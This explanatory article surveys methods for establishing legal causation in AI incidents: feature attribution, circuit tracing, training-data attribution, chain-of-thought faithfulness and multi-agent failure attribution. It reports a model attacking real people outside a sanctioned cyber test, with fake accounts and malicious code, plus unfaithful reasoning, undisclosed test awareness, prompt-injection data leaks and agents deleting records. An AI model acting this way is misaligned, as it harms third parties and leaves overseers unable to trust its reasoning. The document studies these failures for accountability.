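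Some end-to-end systems also produce a list of detected objects, for training or for a display. The list helps explain the crash only if the network's driving commands depended on the same information. A network could list the pedestrian correctly and still steer into her. An expert could test for this by editing the pedestrian out of the recorded sensor data and running it through the same network. If the planned path stayed the same, the network was not responding to her, even if she was on the list, though the test would not show why.

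### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the formula for input i as:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

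Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The formula averages this change over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

For the three failed safeguards that together let an agent delete a customer's accounts, v is 1 if the deletion happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the agent's failure changes v only when the other two failures are already present. S then has two members, so the weight is 2! × 0!/3!, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for each of the other two failures.

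Now suppose that any one of the failures would have been enough on its own. Each failure then makes a difference only when it comes first, with S empty, so its weight is 0! × 2!/3!, which is also 1/3. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although under the but-for test every failure was a cause in the original case and none is a cause in this one. A court that received only the Shapley values could not tell the two cases apart.

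The scores also depend on what "absent" means. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes a baseline value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of baseline heavily influences the result and that the criteria for choosing can be unclear. In the deletion example, suppose the investigator takes the deployer's normal practice as the baseline, and the deployer never used manager approval. Switching approval off then changes nothing, so the lack of approval scores 0 and the other two failures score 1/2 each.

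The choice of baseline can reverse the explanation of a refused loan. A scoring system might give one point for every €1,000 of income and subtract ten for every missed payment. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed three payments would score 0. For a simple sum like this, each input's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the baseline's.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
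|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no missed payments | 0 | +30 | −30 |
| Average applicant: €45,000, one missed payment | 35 | −15 | −20 |
| Average approved applicant: €60,000, one missed payment | 50 | −30 | −20 |

The explanation for a decision on a credit application can change with the reference point. In one case, the applicant's income helped when compared with a baseline of zeros. Missed payments hurt the application most when compared with the average applicant, but low income hurt it most when compared with approved applicants. All three calculations are correct, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point.

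A legal complaint can supply the baseline. If the applicant says that two of the missed payments belonged to somebody else, the natural baseline is the applicant's true record. Only one input then differs, so its Shapley value is the change in the score when someone corrects it. The investigator could get the same answer, 20 points, by running the model once with the right data.

When inputs are correlated, an explanation can also depend on how the method fills in missing values. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a low income and never uses postcodes. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and their postcodes identify them perfectly. One common method fills in a missing input with values typical of people who share the known inputs. The postcode alone is then enough to predict a refusal, so income and postcode each get a score of 0.25. If the software instead draws missing values at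 random from all applicants, income gets 0.5 and postcode gets 0. In a discrimination case, one expert could testify that the postcode accounted for half of the effect, and another that the model ignored it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that methods based on the Shapley value can give credit to features that a model never uses. They also showed that there are many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model, with very different results. There is therefore little reassurance in the common defense that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions, such as the scores adding up to the total.

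Some feature attribution methods have failed a basic test of whether their explanations depend on what a network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, some methods still produced much the same map. Such a map can look convincing in a report on a car crash even though it depends more on the image than on the network.

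### Tracing the computation inside a model

Feature attribution treats the model as a black box, while mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the steps between the input and the output. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of each layer of the model. The transcoder uses many units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

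An attribution graph maps how the features contributed to one output on one fixed prompt. Its nodes are the pieces of the input, the active features and the candidate outputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of the link from a source s to a target t as:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target. A source with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target. Software removes the negligible links, and experts interpret the rest.

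In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had a model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation linked "Dallas" to features for Texas, and those to "Austin". The model could also have associated Dallas directly with Austin, because the two names often appear together. To check, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

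Interventions like this are essential because the graph describes a simplified copy of the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the copy makes the computation linear and freezes attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. The paper also mentions a study that tested whether models plan rhymes. The claim would have been rejected unless a feature predicted the rhyming word before the model wrote it and changing that feature changed the word.

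Frozen attention is a serious limitation for investigating prompt injection. For the agent that emailed a customer's records to a stranger, a graph could show that features arising from the web page contributed to the email address the agent used. But the graph holds the model's attention to the page fixed, so it could not explain why the model gave weight to a stranger's instructions.

The method also works only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many of those prompts were a sentence or two long, whereas an agent may act on tens of thousands of words of instructions, pages and earlier tool results.

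A simpler technique may suit agents better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes software that reads a model's internal state before each action and estimates whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next call is. The researchers tested which features mattered by removing them. An investigator who has the original model and the exact input could take the same reading after an incident. It might show, for instance, that the model's state before the deletion resembled its state before other risky actions. That would help to establish that information about the risk was present in the model, but not that the model used it.

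### Finding the training examples responsible

Neither method explains how the model came to work that way. Training-data attribution addresses this by estimating how an output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. *DATE-LM* (2025) formally defines it as a method that scores every training example's relevance to a chosen set of outputs. Finding the exact change requires retraining the model without the example, which usually takes far too much computation for a large model.

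Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. If there are N training examples, the estimated effect of removing one of them is:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) × gᵀ H⁻¹ h

The loss measures how improbable the output under investigation is under the model. The vector h describes how changes in the model's parameters affect the loss on the training example, and g does the same for the output. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely.

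Influence estimates are approximate even for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model learns the average of five numbers, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 11, which is 5. The estimated effect of removing the 11 is a change of (5 − 11)/5, or −1.2. Recalculating without it gives 3.5, a change of −1.5, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, so researchers also have to approximate H, which adds further error.

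Data attribution methods score how much each training document influenced a model's output. Researchers can test these scores by training many models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the scores predict the models' outputs. They can also compare the methods with a simple text search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the output and doesn't examine the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that text search beats methods like influence functions on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. An expert who presents a high influence score should therefore have to show that it reflects more than similar wording.

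*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that a training document may score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the output, and that earlier evaluations on the huge datasets used for initial training did not check for this. If an agent sends a threatening email, the top-scoring documents might be other emails rather than other threats.

Even with better estimates, duplicated training data would remain a problem. If a harmful passage appears 1,000 times in the data, deleting one copy may change nothing, so no single copy passes the but-for test, just as neither fire does in the two-fires case. The investigator would have to remove the whole group of copies, and would first have to decide which documents belong to it.

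Training-data attribution is more practical for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a small set of its own examples. The influence scores only have to identify examples that plausibly caused the harmful behaviour, because an expert can often remove those examples, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Do stated reasons match the factors that changed the answer?

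A chain of thought appeals to investigators because the model wrote it during the incident and anyone can read it. The METR and Redwood researchers relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a chain of thought can leave out a factor that influenced the action or give a reason that had no effect on it.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint, with acknowledgement rates as low as 25 per cent.

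A later experiment tested 12 models with public weights on six types of hint. Keywords related to the hint appeared in 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an investigator who has only the final answers would miss much of what the reasoning contains. The 87.5 per cent figure is not evidence that models have become more honest, because the earlier work tested different models and a keyword can appear in a passage that dismisses the hint.

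*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If removing the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, that half probably did not determine it. The results varied with the model and the task, so a rate measured on exam questions is weak evidence about an agent deleting files.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has applied a similar idea to a real incident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people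 or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas" and treated them as simulated parts of the test.

If that belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this with replays. They took the summary of earlier work that the model had at a key moment, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the run continue with simulated tools. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the test's limits.

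| Change to the summary | What the model stated when asked | What it did when the task resumed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 pieces of added evidence | Usually that an attack would do harm and was out of scope | Continued the attack |
| 16 pieces of added evidence | More often still that an attack would do harm and was out of scope | Continued the attack in every run observed |
| The same 16, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Not reported | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

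The model's stated reason therefore probably did not determine whether it attacked. An explicit prohibition made much more difference, stopping the attack in 22 of 25 runs, although with so few runs its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The experiment gives better evidence of what would have prevented the attack than of what caused it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of completing the task shaped its conclusions. The invalid arguments they identified all favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. The pattern fits their hypothesis, but they acknowledge that the evidence linking it to training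 is indirect. They also relied heavily on the model's reasoning and answers and had no clear way to verify either. However, they note that they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

Investigators may sometimes have little reasoning to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the AISI replays, the models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs, depending on the model. A model that did not mention the harm may never have taken it into account, or may have done so without writing about it.

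Researchers are trying to recover information that a model's text leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so, and other methods supported this. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so an investigator would need independent evidence for each important claim in them.

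Explanations written after the event deserve even less trust. If someone asks an agent why it deleted a file, it generates a new answer from whatever record it has, which may be unrelated to the original computation. A separate AI explainer has the same weakness. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested three language models as explainers for an agent that adjusted electricity generation to demand. When the agent took a clearly wrong action, the explainers justified it 80 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers corrupted the agent's data, none of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Newer models might do better, but nothing in the design checked whether an explanation was true.

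### Would the methods satisfy a US court?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that a federal judge may consider before admitting scientific evidence from an expert:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how experts use it
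- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Judges apply these flexibly, so a method does not have to satisfy all of them. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. A method that performs well on benchmarks can fail this requirement if the incident looks nothing like the benchmarks.

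| Method | Does it support a claim about one past event? | Is there a known error rate? | Can an opposing expert repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes, about how one output depended on its inputs, relative to a baseline | Only for the calculation; none for identifying legal causes | Yes, with the same model version, input and baseline |
| Attribution graphs | Yes, about one output on one prompt, if interventions confirm it | No general rate | Only with the model's weights and the same transcoders; experts may label features differently |
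| Training-data attribution | Weakly; it is better at explaining a tendency | Benchmark scores, which conflict | Seldom for a whole model; often for fine-tuning |
| Chain of thought | Yes, as a record of what the model wrote; its reasons need testing | Only for artificial tests such as hints | Anyone with the trace can read it, but testing it requires the original model |

Shapley values come closest to meeting the repeatability requirement, because the other side can run the same calculation without seeing inside the model. However, exact calculation is impossible for large models. A credit model with 200 inputs has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of inputs, so the software has to sample them, and the expert should report how much the scores vary between samples. Even if that variation is small, the two sides can get different scores if they use different baselines.

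General acceptance is a problem for methods that examine a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes standards that are still evolving and recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might investigate agent incidents, calls such methods unlikely to be practical in the near term, because researchers disagree about their reliability and developers would have to give extensive access to their models.

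A party might try to avoid these questions by presenting an AI system's explanation without an expert. Proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the tests of Rule 702 to such evidence. Under the latest draft, the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, observes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee decided in May 2026 to study the rule further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that it could not take effect for more than three years.

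The rule might treat a chain of thought differently depending on what it is used to prove. A claimant could use it like any other log, to prove that the model wrote a customer's name before it sent the email. Using it to prove why the model sent the email is closer to offering an opinion, and the claimant would have more reason to call an expert.

### Using the methods to form hypotheses

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating training-data attribution, activation analysis and similar techniques as "forensic indicators", not as automatic proof of causation. A method that is often wrong can still save an investigator a lot of time if someone tests its results another way.

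One proposed approach is illustrated by an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the assistant's database, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm can replay the assistant with the suspect document, but only the developer can examine the training data. In the example, the developer uses training-data attribution to link the behaviour to poisoned training examples, a finding graded as high confidence in the incident report.

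That grade is too high given their own warning. The influence scores would justify a closer look at the highest-ranked examples. To support a high-confidence finding, the developer should fine-tune the model again without those examples, replay the same conversations and show that the steering stops. It should also do a separate run with the same number of unrelated examples removed, because any change to the training data might alter the behaviour. An expert for the other side could repeat both tests with the same data and starting model.

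The other methods can narrow a search in the same way. If Shapley values point to one field in a loan application, the investigator can correct that field and run the model again. If an agent's chain of thought mentions an instruction on a web page, the investigator can remove the instruction and count how often the agent still sends the harmful email. A hypothesis that fails such a test is worth reporting too, particularly when it was the company's preferred explanation.

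The parties should agree on the method, the baseline and the number of runs before anyone sees the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. A court could reduce this risk by requiring each expert to disclose every method they tried.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that methods that explain a single action by an agent cannot account for the failure of a whole run. An investigator therefore has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of steps to examine before using any of these methods on the agent's model.

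## How reliably can automated methods find the step that caused an agent's failure?

Several research groups are trying to build methods that take the trace of a failed run in which several agents worked together, and identify the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. Most of these methods prompt a language model to read the trace in a particular way. The task is hard because one invented fact or misrouted message can pass through several rounds of work, hiding where the failure began (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*).

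*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems whose agents answered questions using tools such as a web browser. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Language models then tried to match the labels by reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half that contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

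Methods from 2026 do much better on the same runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects the steps connected to it by handoffs between agents or by recurring details such as a number. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same accuracy for a method called EMFA. EMFA's result may be more impressive, since its model, unlike CoLFA's, did not receive the correct answer to each question.

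Most Who&When runs are short, however. The 126 runs by automatically designed systems average 8.7 steps, and the other 58 average 51.6. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The paper's own method, RCTA, found the exact step that caused the failure in fewer than a quarter of them.

| Benchmark | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
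|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of the original methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | EMFA (average over all 184 runs) | About 69% | About 45% |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The scores for naming the responsible agent are less impressive than they look, because on LongRCA Bench, always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3 per cent of the time.

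### Two definitions of the step to find

Researchers define the step that caused a failure in different ways. Let τ be the trace of a failed run, and let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the decisive error. Here, τₜ is the run that would have followed if someone had corrected the mistake at step t and left the earlier steps alone. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Here, πₜ is the original run up to and including step t, and c is a feasible continuation of that run.

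| Target | Definition |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 } |
| Inevitable failure | min { t : Z(πₜ + c) = 1 for every feasible c } |

The first is the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. The second is the earliest step after which nothing could have.

In the first definition, Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means removing every later mistake too, the decisive error is always the first mistake. *ReCast* (2026) has a clearer version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step and may fail again. The second definition depends on what counts as feasible. A language model whose output is partly random has some tiny chance of stopping before almost any action, so someone has to decide how likely a rescue must be to count as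 feasible.

### One deletion, four possible answers

Suppose a company asks a team of agents to delete the records of customers who closed their accounts more than seven years ago.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Gives the task to the records agent |
| 2 | Records agent | Exports the customer table |
| 3 | Records agent | Misreads the opening dates as closing dates and lists 4,000 customers, many of them still active |
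| 4 | Records agent | Sends the list to the checker |
| 5 | Checker | Confirms that every date is more than seven years old and approves the list |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Orders the deletion |
| 7 | Database agent | Writes the command |
| 8 | Database agent | Runs the command, which deletes the records permanently |

The decisive error is step 3. If the records agent had used the right column, the list would have been correct and the deletion harmless. A better check at step 5 would also have prevented the failure, but step 3 counts as decisive under the definition because it came earlier. That rule is a convention, so it doesn't show that the misreading mattered more than the weak check.

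Failure becomes inevitable only at step 8, because any of the agents could still have noticed the problem before then. Chen and colleagues add a rule that gives a third answer, step 5. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching mistakes, they attribute the failure to the step where it misses one. This rule conflicts with their formula, because the run was still recoverable after step 5.

The formula also fits the tasks in these benchmarks poorly. An agent answering a question can usually correct itself until it submits the answer, so nearly every failure would become inevitable only at the end. But in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the labelled steps cluster near the beginning, where the orchestrator makes its plan, so the annotators must have applied a looser standard.

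An investigator might give a fourth answer, that the database let an agent permanently delete thousands of records without a person's permission. Somebody left out the permission check when setting up the system, perhaps months earlier, and a method that has to choose among recorded steps can never identify that omission. Adding the check may still be the most useful repair, because it could stop deletions that begin with different mistakes.

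### What fuller traces added

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures from these logs. In the deletion example, a log of outputs alone might not show whether the records agent misread the table or received one with the wrong headings.

The TraceElephant benchmark used software placed between the agents and the language model to record every request and reply, along with tool results. It also kept each system's configuration, code and a working copy for replays. The runs came from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent, and 220 of the 380 failed. The table gives the results for a method that used the older model GPT-4o and could look up individual steps.

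| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and configuration | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus replay | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and configuration helped much more together than either did alone. That makes sense, because an investigator can't judge whether an agent made a mistake without knowing both what it received and what its job was.

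Replay helped only slightly, raising the number of correctly identified steps from 67 to 73. The method proposed up to three candidate errors, altered the input at each candidate step to steer the agent away from the error, and examined the next three steps. Chen and colleagues kept this window short because chance has more influence over longer ones, and because a badly designed system may fail even after a good correction. The replays therefore tested whether the agent's behaviour improved over those few steps, but did not establish whether the whole run would have succeeded.

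Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8 per cent for errors in the first third of a run and 52 per cent for those in the last third. Late errors tend to leave visible signs such as a contradiction or a failed command, whereas a bad plan may do no visible damage for a long time.

### DCFA: a dependency graph

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, try to separate harmless slips from the error that decided the outcome. Their method works in five stages:

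1. A language model lists the steps that look wrong and gives a reason for each.
2. It draws a link from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It proposes a decisive error, using the links and the whole trace.
4. It writes a corrected version of the trace. For each step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, has a model predict the outcome, and measures how closely the prediction matches the right answer. If S(i) is that similarity, the credit for correcting step i is S(i) − S(i−1).
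5. Starting from the proposed error, it follows the links forwards and backwards for as long as it finds steps with positive credit. A model then chooses among the steps collected.

In one example, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short computer program. At step 8 the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on. At step 12 an assistant used them to invent a solution. The method's first three stages identified step 9 as the cause, and the last two changed the answer to step 12. Wang and colleagues explain that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fully resolved the failure, and that correcting step 12 would have helped most.

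In the fourth stage, the two halves of the joined trace may be inconsistent. In the deletion example, a corrected step 3 would be followed by the original steps 4 to 8, in which the agents still send, approve and delete the faulty list. A model that accepted those steps as written would keep predicting harm until step 8 was also corrected, and would then attribute the failure to step 8. The method also needs the right answer in advance, which is easy to supply for a quiz question but harder for a contract negotiation.

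Across six models, the method found an average of 44.8 per cent of the labelled steps in the shorter Who&When runs and 20.7 per cent in the longer ones. Luo and colleagues reran it with two newer models and got broadly similar results, except that one of them reached 31 per cent on the longer runs.

### EMFA: following the error's path

Liao and colleagues instead start from the step where the failure becomes visible. For the deletion, EMFA would work roughly as follows.

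A model first uses the task to determine what success requires, then searches the end of the trace for the step that exposes the failure, here step 8. Next it divides the trace into subtasks and links each step that produced information to the steps that used it. It follows these links back from step 8 through the command, the order and the list to the exported table. It then reads the same steps forwards and labels what happened to the error at each one. Step 3 introduces the error, and steps 4, 6 and 7 pass it on.

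A separate search looks for loops, in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful attempt. This run has none, but removing the search lowered accuracy on the shorter Who&When runs from 50 to 33.3 per cent. EMFA keeps at most two candidates from each search. For each candidate, a model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, EMFA applies rules that favour the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on. Here it would probably choose step 3.

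Those rules suit the Who&When labels, and that fit may account for some of the method's success. EMFA's first stage looks for the agents' final answer, so an investigator would also have to adapt it. In a real incident, the agents may do the damage halfway through, carry on working and report success at the end.

Results for such methods can be hard to reproduce. CHIEF, an earlier method that also links steps in a graph, has a published score of 29.3 per cent on the longer Who&When runs, but it scored 10 to 14 per cent when Luo and colleagues reran it with different models.

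### How good are the labels?

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and people often disagree about the label. The three experts who labelled the 184 Who&When runs spent about 84 hours on them and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own first-round labels as uncertain. They settled the uncertain labels by discussion.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In seven of those, it found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones, so some of its mismatches may not have been mistakes.

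Longer runs are harder for people too. When two LongRCA annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it had reviewed. A method that scores 24 per cent on these labels does badly, but a single human reader might not do much better.

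*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to look for one right answer. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. In one illustration, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. The researchers also ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often the model attributed the failure to them, and compared that ranking with one based on the experts' votes. Most of the models matched the experts' ranking far better than chance.

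The argument is persuasive for cases like the deletion, where any of several corrections would have worked. But disagreement doesn't prove that every answer is right. The experts marked the steps by reading, and testing might show that some of their marks are wrong.

Researchers can avoid the disagreement by inserting a known error into a run, but inserted errors can have a recognisable style. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark made this way. For the two systems in it that record agents' reasoning, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs. Because it could not check a step against the rest of the trace, it must have relied on the style of the inserted errors.

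In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of the untrained models they tested fell by at most 9 points. A court that heard only the first score would badly overestimate the reliability of such a tool.

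Similar caution applies to other models trained to find the faulty step. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that a trained model reached 63.3 per cent step accuracy on TracerTraj, a benchmark with automatically generated labels. Xu and Gao did not audit TracerTraj, so their work does not show whether it has the same flaw.

### Judging a correction and running it

Both definitions concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the Who&When experts did not run the corrections they imagined. EMFA and DCFA also rely on a model's judgement of what a correction would do. Agreement between such a method and a label therefore means that two untested judgements about a counterfactual match.

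Ma and colleagues test explanations of a failure by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the system from there. Their method splits a long run into separate attempts wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan may fail for its own reasons. For each attempt, a model proposes a faulty step and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and the system continues with the earlier steps unchanged. This turned 18 per cent of the failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28 per cent on another, and it confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the proposed explanations. The rest stayed unresolved, though a reader of the original trace might have found them convincing.

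Even if a rerun with a new instruction succeeds, an investigator needs unchanged reruns for comparison. The new instruction may also be better than anyone could reasonably have expected at the time. Its success would then show a way to avoid the failure, but not that the old instruction was a mistake.

Reruns can reveal, but not resolve, cases where two errors are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the database agent also fails to limit the command to the list at step 7 and deletes the whole customer table. Correcting only step 3 or only step 7 would not save the active customers' records. If the system just carries on after each correction, no step meets the definition of a decisive error.

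Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That would be step 7, because correcting it would limit the loss to 4,000 records. This choice is reasonable for someone repairing the system, but the method works only if the harm comes in degrees. If the outcome is simply pass or fail, correcting either step alone would not prevent the failure, so the method cannot rank one error above the other.

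### From a step to a legal cause

The decisive error resembles a but-for cause, but it must be an agent's recorded step, and only the earliest such step counts. The legal test has neither restriction, so in the original deletion example, the misreading, the missed check and the missing permission check could all be but-for causes, and a court could consider the parties behind each.

The choice of definition could therefore favour one side in a lawsuit. If one company supplied the records agent and another supplied the checker, the first company's expert would prefer the rule that points to step 5, and the second company's expert would prefer the decisive error. Each could cite a published method. A judge should ask each expert which definition the method uses and whether the result would change under the other definition.

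The "responsible agent" is only a software component with a role in the system, so identifying it correctly does not establish which company had the relevant duty, knowledge and control. Wang and colleagues say their method is not meant as "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability". Identifying a step also does not give the probability that correcting it would have prevented the harm, which an investigator can estimate only from repeated runs.

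### Sorting long logs

These methods are more useful for deciding what to read first. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes 50 failed runs with a median log of 286,000 tokens, roughly the length of two long novels. A method that made the model Opus 4.8 keep searching the log over several turns raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false ones, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply letting the model continue raised the score only to 0.479. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the relevant passages.

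Even an inexact answer can save time. On LongRCA Bench, CoLFA came within five steps of the labelled step in 36 per cent of runs. A randomly placed 11-step window would contain that step in only about 7 per cent of runs of average length. CoLFA also used about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with 52,000 for a single reading of the full trace, so an investigator could run it on thousands of traces.

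Combining different models also helps. On the longer runs studied by In and colleagues, the best single model scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' ranking, and the best combination of three models scored 0.50. An investigator could start with the steps that several models pick and replay the run with each of those steps corrected.

A false lead does little harm if a replay exposes it, but a cause that the automated method misses may never be found. The investigator should therefore also work backwards by hand from the harmful action, through at least the few steps before it, and list the permissions and settings that allowed the action.
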